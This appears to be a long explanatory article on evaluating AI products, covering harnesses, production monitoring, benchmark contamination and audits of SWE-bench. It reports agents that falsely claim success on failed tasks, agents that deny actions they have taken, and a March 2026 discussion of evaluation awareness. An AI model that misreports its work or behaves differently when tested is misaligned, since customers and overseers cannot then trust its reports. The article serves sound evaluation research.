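# Evaluating AI products in use: public benchmarks, custom offline tests and production monitoring

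## What is evaluated when an AI product is in use

Evaluating an AI product means measuring how well software built on an AI model does its job, on test cases before release and with real users afterwards. The product may be a coding assistant, a search tool or a chatbot that answers a shop's customers. Most such products run on a large language model, a program that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and the unit by which model providers usually charge. The companies that train these models publish their scores on standard tests, and a team choosing a model tends to look there first. But customers use the whole product, and the model's scores don't measure all of it. The product also includes the software that gives the model its instructions and documents and carries out its actions, as well as the servers and settings used to run the model.

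Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent, a model that can use tools as well as write replies, handle refund requests. The shop needs a written policy for the agent and could use the one in *τ-bench* (2024), a public benchmark for customer-service agents. Under that policy, the agent must identify the customer by email address or by name and postcode. Before it changes an order in the database, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. It hands the customer to a person only when the request falls outside what it can do. The shop then adds two rules of its own: no refunds more than 30 days after delivery, and none above $100 without human approval.

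A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model the policy, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to look up the order, and the harness runs the lookup and returns the result. The model then outputs a message asking the customer to confirm the refund. After the customer says yes, the model outputs a refund request, which the harness passes to the payment system. The customer then reads "Your refund has been processed." The trace is the full record of this exchange, including the tool calls.

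### The parts around the model

Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice among leading models. For example, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 45.9% of the tasks under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. The scores of the six leading models under the standardised harness were within 4.9 percentage points of one another.

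Most figures of this sort come from single runs, but a model's score usually changes when it repeats the same tasks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three coding harnesses and, as a control, reran them with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with the same harness. On 445 tasks, the data ruled out a gap of more than 5 points between harnesses in eight of twelve comparisons. With Qwen3.8-27B, however, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below its two rivals, apparently because it does not continue replies that hit a length limit, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it scored 14 points above one of them. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, and three to four times as much with another.

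Liu and Han have the better evidence, since a gap between two harnesses means little until one knows how much results vary between runs of the same harness. However, their tasks are mostly programming. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, which are much closer to the refund agent, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.733 under one harness and 0.533 under another. There were only 15 tasks, so the gap amounts to three tasks, and single-trial noise was about two tasks.

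*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) reports a larger customer service experiment, which ran four models in five harnesses on 156 cases in a simulated bank and checked whether the agents followed the bank's rules. Averaged over the models, the harnesses differed little, from 87.3% to 92.1% of cases correct. But one model fell from 93.6% when a reviewer checked every action to 82.1% when the agent had to search for the policy, and from first to last among the four models. Another model's score barely changed. The formal test for whether harness effects differ between models fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07), but Liu and Han also found that the effects depend on the model, as did *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work. These results suggest that many harness changes will do little for quality, and that a team is unlikely to guess in advance which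 ones will help.

The next part of the product to evaluate is its data. The refund agent can apply the 30-day rule only if it has the rule and the delivery date. In Huyut's search harness, agents broke the bank's rules in 17.1% of episodes when the search returned no relevant section of the manual, and in 10.3% when it returned one. According to *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a ranking of models on examination questions is a poor guide to how they behave when software fetches documents for them to answer from.

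Settings include how long the model may reason before it answers and the standing instructions that precede every conversation. A well-meant edit to those instructions can cause a regression, a loss of quality caused by a change to the product. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added generic rules to the prompt of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, that had to answer from documents and cite them. The number of cases it passed fell from 26 out of 30 to 9, although the model itself had not changed. The study is too small to estimate how often this happens across products, but it shows that even edits that look harmless need testing.

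Services that offer a model under the same name can perform differently, because companies run the same open model differently on their servers. *Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B and finds that overall quality varies by 4.8 points and the waiting time of the slowest requests by a factor of 2.9. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes some mundane causes of such differences. Some providers cut answers short, and one never received the setting for reasoning effort, so all three levels performed alike.

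### Four sources of evidence

A team can test the whole product in a controlled setting, but it must first define success. A task is one test case, such as a customer whose kettle was delivered 12 days ago and who should receive one refund of $40. A trial is one attempt at the task. A model's output varies from run to run, so a single trial shows little about how reliably the product completes the task. A grader determines whether the trial succeeded. The grader can be code that queries the refunds table, a person, or a second language model, called a model judge, that reads the conversation.

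The team's own collection of such tasks is its offline test suite. The other three sources are public benchmarks, A/B tests (which randomly assign each user to one of two versions of the product) and production monitoring (which continuously measures the live system).

| Source | What stays fixed | Whose tasks | What it measures | When the result arrives | Who bears a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
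| Public benchmark | Tasks and scoring; the harness only if the testers fix it | The benchmark authors' | How many published tasks a model completes in some harness | Often before the team has built anything | Nobody |
| Offline test suite | The team's tasks, graders and test database | The team's, ideally drawn from real failures | Whether this version of the product does its own job | Before release, after each change | Nobody, if test refunds move no money |
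| A/B test | Everything but the change under test; chance balances the users | Real users' | The difference the change makes to users' results | After days or weeks | Users who get the worse version |
| Production monitoring | Nothing: users, requests and data all shift | Real users' | Quality signals, errors, cost and waiting times in live use | Continuously, but after the event | Users, until the team notices |

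The shop can use a public benchmark to shortlist models. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, has a retail section in which one model plays the customer and another plays the agent. A high score there is decent evidence that a model can follow that type of policy, but no evidence that it can apply the shop's $100 limit or use its payment system. The score may also be too high if the model's training data included the questions.

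The offline suite covers that limit and that payment system, and because its tasks stay the same from one version to the next, it can expose a regression before customers encounter it. Its weakness is that it tests only the situations somebody thought to include. It may miss customers who send photographs of the wrong kettle, or who ask for two refunds in one message and then change their minds about one. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observes that tests before release mostly take place in controlled environments, which cannot account for the dynamics of real use.

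An A/B test includes those customers and still makes a fair comparison. If a random half of them get the new version, and fewer of that half than of the other half write in again about the same refund, the new version is the likely cause. The test takes time and needs enough traffic to tell a real difference from chance. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, adds that an A/B test covers only changes that a team deploys, and that the numbers alone do little to explain why a result changed.

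Production monitoring covers every user and every request. It includes user complaints and traces read by staff, as well as automatic measurements. Nobody has written down in advance what should happen for each live request, so the team has to infer whether the product succeeded from signs such as a thumbs-down, a repeat message or a model judge's verdict.

These differences can change the result for the same product. In a pilot, NIST (2025) tested chatbots as finished applications, once with a fixed list of prompts and once with people using them in realistic settings, and scored the risk from 0 to 10. By the annotators' labels, a meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts and 3.56 with people, while a travel planner scored 0.72 and 3.06. The fixed lists had only eight prompts for meals and five for travel, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, a team that ran only the fixed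 prompts would have overestimated the meal planner's risk in use and greatly underestimated the travel planner's.

### "Refund processed"

Whatever the source of evidence, the grader has to check the result of the agent's actions. The refund agent can write "Your refund has been processed" when the payment system returned an error, or when the agent never requested a refund. Anthropic's guide therefore separates the trace from the outcome, which here is the state of the database at the end of the trial. If the grader reads only the reply, it will pass a trial in which the customer received no refund. It needs to query the refunds table to catch the failure.

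Agents often claim success on tasks they have failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined public τ²-bench runs by agents from eight model families. In retail, 895 of 4,029 runs failed, and in 47% of those failures, or about one retail run in ten, the agent's last message claimed success. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the agent falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. Messages were labelled by matching text patterns, and a hand check of 200 failures across all the benchmark's domains agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time. The retail rate may not hold in a real shop, where the mix of requests will differ.

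An agent can also deny an action it has taken. Huyut's bank agents broke a rule in 287 episodes, and in 26% of those, two model judges agreed that the agent had told the customer it had not done what it had just done. Typically, the agent cancelled a loan after the 14-day window had closed and then, when the customer asked for an exception, explained that the window had closed. In the shop, the equivalent would be issuing a refund on day 40 and then politely refusing it. Anyone reading only the conversation would mark it as correct. Huyut treats the 26% as approximate, partly because the scripted follow-up message may have invited the denials, but whatever the exact figure, the grader should read the log of actions.

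### Combining the methods

Since every source misses something, the usual advice is to use several. Anthropic's guide applies the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering to evaluation. In this model, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and another slice may stop a failure that gets through the first.

The point about single layers seems right, but the benefit of stacking them depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose each of the four sources misses one fault in five. If the misses are independent, one fault in 625 gets past all four (0.2⁴). If they all miss the same faults, one in five still reaches customers, and the team has paid for four methods that catch no more than one would.

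Evidence suggests that different layers of evaluation can miss the same errors. Advani tested whether five model judges could tell false claims of success from real ones, using several kinds of prompt, including checklists and the full task specification. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, largely because the judges took a confident closing message as a sign of success. A team that used such a judge both in its offline tests and on live conversations would have the same weakness in both. Huyut's reviewer, a second copy of the agent's own model, had a similar limit. It cut rule violations overall from 9.6% to 6.4% of episodes, but the agents were right about the loan-withdrawal deadline 66.7% of the time with or without it, presumably because both copies miscounted the days, an error that a few lines of date-checking code would avoid.

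Different evaluation methods can also miss the same problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how, in spring 2026, a default setting, a harness bug and a line in the standing instructions made the product worse while the model's servers ran normally. At first, neither the offline tests nor the staff's own use reproduced what users were reporting.

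## Experiments on benchmark contamination

The shop will probably shortlist models for its refund agent by their public benchmark scores. Those scores can be too high because the questions are on the web, often with their answers, and a model may be exposed to this material in training or during the test itself. This exposure is called contamination.

The most obvious form of contamination is an exact copy of a test question in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish what they train on. They found at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word. The developers have since corrected the mistake. Training data can also contain a paraphrase or translation of a question, or a near-identical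 exercise with different names and numbers. Such exercises are probably becoming more common because developers now use models to write training material in bulk. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that training data can include the document a question was based on or later online discussion of the benchmark, both of which are easy to overlook. An agent that can search the web may also find the answer during the test.

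### What exposure does to a score

Suppose a model has seen a share c of a benchmark's items. Let a be its accuracy on the items it has not seen, and m its accuracy on those it has. Then:

observed score = (1 − c)a + cm

For example, if a model answers 60% of uncontaminated questions correctly (a), 30% of the benchmark is contaminated (c), and the model answers 95% of the contaminated questions correctly (m), it scores 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 95% = 42% + 28.5% = 70.5%. It would rank 5.5 points above a clean model that scores 65% on a leaderboard, although the clean model is better at new questions.

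The inflation is c(m − a), or 10.5 points here. With the same a and m, the first model would match the second after seeing one item in seven. But a model that already gets 90% of unseen items right would gain only 1.5 points from the same exposure, because it has fewer errors to correct. The formula assumes that seen and unseen items are equally hard. It also assumes that seeing some items does not change accuracy on the rest, which turns out to be doubtful.

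### Planting test questions in training data

The cleanest way to measure m − a is to plant some test questions in the training data and keep others out. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues did this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), using questions from seven benchmarks and models with up to 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest model scored 52.1% on questions left out of its training data, 67.6% on questions planted four times, 82.3% on those planted 12 times and 95.4% on those planted 144 times. Planting questions four times raised this model's score by nearly 16 points, but raised the score of the smallest model, which had 124 million parameters, by only 6.

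However, those models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, far fewer than recent models. Bordt and colleagues found that further training on fresh text reduces the gain. They inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an earlier and larger open model, and its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. In the 124-million-parameter model, enough fresh text erased the effect of even 144 copies. These results are a serious argument against assuming that every stray copy of a benchmark in the training data invalidates a model's score.

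The effect of contamination depends on when in training a model sees the test material and how many times. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, one of each pair on ordinary text and the other on the same text with planted passages and test questions. In the smaller models, they also varied when the planted text appeared. Models that saw it only in the first quarter of training had not memorised it by the end, while those that saw it only in the last quarter memorised more than those that saw it throughout. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, reanalysed the published accuracies and estimated a gain in accuracy of about 1 point for a single copy, 21 points for 16 copies and 40 for 256.

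Commercial models also go through fine-tuning, a later phase in which developers train on a smaller set of chosen examples. No long run of new text follows, so the model has little chance to forget benchmark questions it saw by accident. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. With 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks, it averaged 53.3%. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average to 61.2%, so contamination gave only part of the gain that came from much more clean data. Forgetting is a good reason to worry less about accidental contamination early in training, but it offers little protection against contamination near the end.

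### Do paraphrases inflate scores too?

All these experiments except one part of *Hubble* used exact copies. The evidence on reworded questions conflicts.

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, to the training data of small models. Ten copies had almost no effect on scores, while about 100 raised them to their ceiling. When they reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to practically zero. The *Hubble* experiment similarly found that models trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, still failed the original questions.

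Spiesberger and colleagues got a very different result when they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over short narratives. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and rose just as much on the half they had left out. They then repeated the test at what they considered a realistic level of contamination, four near-duplicates of each question per 10,000 training examples. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the omitted half than after fine-tuning on uncontaminated data.

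The term "realistic" calls for some caution, because Spiesberger and colleagues estimated the dose from MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and then applied it to MuSR, for which they had found no near-duplicates in Olmo's data. Part of the gap for Olmo also arose because the clean model got worse during fine-tuning. On ZebraLogic, reworked puzzles barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered the model's score by more than 8 points.

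Still, the two sets of findings are probably compatible. The models of Schaeffer and colleagues could initially solve almost no competition mathematics, so they could learn only the exact wording. Olmo 3 already solved two thirds of the MuSR puzzles, and in the first experiment it trained on worked solutions by a stronger model, so it could learn how to solve puzzles of this type. If so, exposure raises a as well as m, and an auditor who compares seen with unseen items from the same benchmark will miss the part of the inflation that comes from a.

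Whether these gains count as inflation is debatable. Training on reworked MBPP exercises also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks much like learning to program. For MuSR, the score on a related detective benchmark stayed flat, but Olmo scored so close to chance there that the comparison is weak. For a team choosing a model, the gain is useful only if its users bring tasks of that kind.

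### A twin for an old test: GSM1k

Planting requires control over training, so for finished models researchers can instead write a new test that matches the old one and see whether scores drop. The best-known attempt is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), which examined GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems on which the leading models by then scored over 95%. The researchers paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from a language model, and kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

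The models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on the matched set of new problems than on the original benchmark. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, did about equally well on both sets. Even the models that dropped could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved over half the new problems.

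A difference in difficulty can't plausibly explain the drops in score. Zhang and colleagues matched GSM1k to GSM8k on the number of steps and the size of the answers. They then gave 19 people sets of five problems with one from GSM1k among them, and these people picked it out 21.8% of the time, where guessing gives 20%. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k was if anything slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8k also did about equally well on both, but models that old solve so few of these problems that this check adds little.

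The good result for leading models is harder to interpret. GSM8k may have been absent from their training data, or it may have been present but made little difference because the models could solve the problems without it. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. In the formula, c may have been large while m − a was close to zero. Contamination would then barely inflate a strong model's score on school arithmetic, but it could still inflate its score on a harder benchmark. GSM1k is now of historical interest, since Zhang and colleagues promised to publish the problems by June 2025 at the latest.

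### Tasks newer than the model

An easier way to get unseen questions is to use ones published after a model's training cutoff, the date after which no new text entered its training data. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected problems from programming contests, labelled each with its contest date, and scored each model on the problems released after its cutoff.

A DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of problems from May 2023 on the contest site LeetCode, but almost none of those from September. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems from after its training cutoff. Several other models showed no such drop over the same months, which makes it less likely that the contests had become harder. DeepSeek's scores also didn't collapse on problems from a second site, AtCoder. Both comparisons suggest that the models had trained on LeetCode problems.

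Without comparisons like these, a drop in scores after a model's training cutoff is weak evidence of contamination. Zhang and Stadie asked five leading models to forecast events whose outcomes became known only after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, presumably because their background knowledge was more up to date for events close to the cutoff. A before-and-after comparison can't separate this legitimate advantage from contamination.

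Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden change in performance at a model's training cutoff, because useful background knowledge should go stale gradually, while memorised answers stop at the cutoff. On LiveCodeBench, they found that GPT-4o's advantage over later models fell by 9 percentage points at its cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither model showed a significant sudden change at the other dates they tried. These are among the few estimates of score inflation for named commercial models, but they apply only to problems from around the cutoff, and the data did not support extending them to the whole benchmark.

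The absence of a drop in accuracy after a model's training cutoff does not rule out contamination. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write 1,643 questions from dated mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. But when the questions were fill-in-the-blank passages from abstracts, accuracy fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points on one collection of papers and 0.7 to 2.3 on another. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench problems also fell after the cutoff, but the drop disappeared when a model rewrote the problems. The form of a question can therefore hide a model's exposure to its source. It may also make that exposure less useful, in which case scores on the rewritten test are less inflated. An auditor cannot tell which has happened from the absence of a drop alone.

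*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent drop in models' scores on recent exams, whose questions came out after most of the models' training cutoffs. This is evidence that memorised questions are not the main reason for the high scores, though it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution.

Dated tests also expire, because each new model has a later training cutoff. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on AI-written code, version 6 of LiveCodeBench is now used only for comparison with earlier work. The last public set of its successor, LiveCodeBench Pro, covers July to September 2025, so testers of a model with a 2026 cutoff must collect newer contest problems themselves. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, which use real software repairs, still receive new tasks.

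### Answers found during the test

A training cutoff does not prevent contamination when the model can search the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports what such agents retrieved while answering six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation sites have copied widely, the main test agent found a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. It answered 97.5% of one large group of these questions correctly, compared with 84.4% of the questions for which it found only signs of the benchmark. If the two groups were equally hard, the formula gives an inflation of about 3 points.

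Wang and colleagues report a maximum inflation of 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. There is less evidence for this figure. It appears to compare the agent's score on all the questions, 24.8%, with its score on the 77 for which no trace of the benchmark was found, 20.8%. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could raise its score by 2 points at most. On another of the medical sets, the agent scored higher on the questions with no trace of the benchmark than on the full set.

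Anthropic encountered contamination in BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, because some of the answers had leaked online. When Claude Opus 4.6 worked as a team of agents, an improved check flagged 11 solutions that the model had not reached as intended. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 problems. The model still solved eight, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic discusses the case in a March 2026 post on evaluation awareness, which means a model recognising that it is being tested. This is a separate concern from leaked answers because a model that recognises a test may behave differently with customers.

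### Methods of detection

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the test questions, usually by looking for runs of words or tokens that appear in both. The result can depend on how long a run must be to count as a match. In the contamination check for *HRM-Text* (2026), a small language model, matches of 13 tokens gave a statistically significant sign of contamination on one benchmark, but matches of 20 tokens gave none.

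This kind of search misses almost all reworded test items. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on near-duplicates they had already identified in Olmo's data. For CodeForces, a set of contest problems, the best single filter removed 6.5% of the near-duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the filters together removed only 0.6%. Commercial developers rarely release their training data, so outsiders usually cannot run even this weak test.

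Auditors can test whether a model has memorized a benchmark by giving it the start of an item and checking whether it reproduces the rest, as they have done with solutions from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. They can also measure how much probability the model assigns to the exact text. In the GSM1k experiment, models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's wording also tended to have scores that fell further on GSM1k, a new test written to match GSM8k, although the relationship was loose (r² = 0.36).

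*Excess Separability* describes a more careful version, which uses the order of the questions. A model that has never seen a benchmark should not assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. A model that does has probably seen the file. The test gives a valid measure of statistical significance, but it misses paraphrases and questions that appeared one at a time in the training data.

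Some benchmark authors also add a canary string, a random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, to their files. Developers can then find and discard documents that contain it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data almost certainly included a marked file. But people who copy the questions to a forum usually omit the string, so a model that can't reproduce it may still have seen every question.

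Every method can miss exposure that matters, and small samples make detection harder. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes the share of a benchmark that enters training from the share of exposed items among those an auditor checks. Only the second determines the audit's chance of finding anything. If 5% of a benchmark has leaked, a sample of 100 items will contain about five exposed ones, and noise can easily hide an effect on five items. Zhang and Stadie acknowledge this limit in their own work. They compared four leading models with other companies' models on forecasting questions and found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff, but the test could have missed small effects. A jump did appear when they compared one of the four, GPT-5.5, with real-time forecasts from earlier models in its family.

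Detecting contamination is not enough to determine how many points to subtract from a model's score, because a model can memorize a test item without using that memory to answer.

### Why a commercial model's inflation is hard to know

The planted-item experiments establish that exposure to test questions raises accuracy on them. In *Hubble*, the paired models differ only in the planted text, and the planted questions and their number of repetitions were chosen at random, so the extra accuracy on those questions must come from exposure. Twin tests and dated tasks use models that are already trained, so they have to rule out other explanations one by one. GSM1k did this well for differences in difficulty, and LiveCodeBench did it reasonably well by using a second contest site.

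These results are hard to apply to a model on a shop's shortlist, because the size of the effect depends on the model, the number of copies, their wording and when they appear in training, and companies seldom publish the last three. From the score alone, an outsider cannot tell whether a reported 70.5% comes from the contaminated model in the example above or from a clean model that gets 70.5% of new questions right. Zhang and Stadie prove a general version of this for questions with known dates. Without outside information, inflation could account for any share of the score on the older questions, from none to all of it, and adding more questions does not narrow that range.

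In a correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained on data from both the public training set and the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. It had earlier reported training only on the first set. Anthropic replaced the public test scores in its chart with scores from a semi-private set on which it had not trained. These scores are more useful for choosing a model than an estimate of how much the public test scores were inflated, and a team's own unpublished tasks have the same advantage.

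A developer could also measure the inflation directly. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes planting some test items in the training data to learn how memorisation shows up in that model, then using this to correct the score on the rest. Its simulation uses the *Hubble* models and test sets of 500 questions, 30% of them contaminated, and treats the clean twin's answers as the truth. A commercial developer normally has no clean twin, so it would need to plant the items instead, and it would have to decide to do so before training begins.

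## Audits of public benchmarks

A public score can also mislead because the benchmark is faulty. Its grader may reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, and this can go unnoticed until someone checks the tasks one by one. The best-documented audits are of SWE-bench, a family of programming benchmarks whose scores developers routinely quote when they launch a model.

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) that one of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a patch, which is a set of changes to that code. The grader then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once a patch fixes the issue. The second group passed on the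 old code and must still pass, to check that the patch has not broken something else. The model never sees the tests, and it fails the task if any test in either group fails.

Tasks like those in SWE-bench are easy to collect because the tests already exist. But programmers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so a different correct fix may fail. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove such tasks. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

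### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, February 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

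The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the audited tasks. For example, one issue is a request for pylint, a code-checking tool, to show Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the issue doesn't include that name. A patch that produces the right diagrams with a differently named function fails with an import error.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue did not mention. One task comes from a set of changes to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three bugs in the same function. The issue describes only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

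The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, though the news site The Decoder reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. The true share may be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, which also makes it hard to find the opposite fault, tests so lax that wrong patches pass.

If those 82 tasks were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best model. A benchmark is saturated when models pass nearly all the solvable tasks, and it then measures little of any further progress. In an example from Anthropic's guide, the code-review startup Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-step coding tests did not capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Chance also matters more near the ceiling, because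 the gaps between models shrink. At a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone is about 1.8 points.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that is not explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

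To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task, its solution and 15 turns to vary its questions. A model judge rated how much each answer revealed. If the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

All three models recalled details of at least some tasks, but the published examples are not equally convincing. GPT-5.2 reproduced a two-line fix from a fragment of the issue, but the fragment described the bug so fully that a good programmer might have guessed the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word, but the fix had deleted that comment, so the model could have learned it from any older copy of the project. The Gemini example is the most convincing. Given only a task's ID, which consists of the project's name and a number, Gemini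 3 Flash output details of the issue and the fix, including the line numbers.

The probe shows that the models had seen material behind some of the tasks, but it does not measure how much this raised their scores. Working that out would require knowing how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall and how much better models do on tasks they have seen. OpenAI reports evidence that they do better, but gives neither figure. The 31 surprising successes are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. Memory may have contributed less than that, if GPT-5.2 guessed some of the hidden requirements, or more, if memory also helped it with ordinary tasks.

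Overly strict tests lower scores while contamination raises them, so it is unclear whether scores are too high or too low overall. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting scores. The published evidence doesn't quite establish that conclusion, but saturation and the 82 faulty tasks were reason enough to retire the benchmark for the strongest models.

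### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers instead report scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. In the same kind of probe, no model had reproduced a complete fix from SWE-Bench Pro word for word. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

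OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains the decision. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times. A researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. These percentages are shares of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. The 445 unflagged tasks may contain further faults, but OpenAI describes no control group of unflagged tasks, so it is also hard to tell how readily the reviewers called a task broken.

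The audit again found strict tests and unstated requirements. It also found misleading instructions. One task from the Open Library project asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

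A top score of 80.3%, or 587 tasks passed, is oddly high for a benchmark with this many faults. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lax tests could account for about 69 of those, which leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with some other main fault. A model could pass such tasks by guessing an unstated requirement or inferring it from nearby code, but it may also have seen the answer. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's change history.

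An earlier audit had also suggested that the tests were too strict. In May 2026 the company Datacurve drew 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a model judge whether each patch worked. According to VentureBeat, the benchmark's tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Datacurve gives 25% and 8%. At VentureBeat's rates, a model that always wrote correct patches would score 76%.

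Datacurve has an interest in this result because it makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reports error rates of 1.1% and 0.3%. Its judge could also be wrong, and 30 tasks is a small sample. But the sample was random, whereas OpenAI's reviewers looked only at tasks a filter had flagged. Because the two audits selected tasks differently, they support each other better than two similar audits would.

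Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index with DeepSWE, which, Epoch AI notes, runs agents without internet access. The change raised GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73. A team that picked the higher-ranked of the two would have chosen differently a month later, even if neither model had changed.

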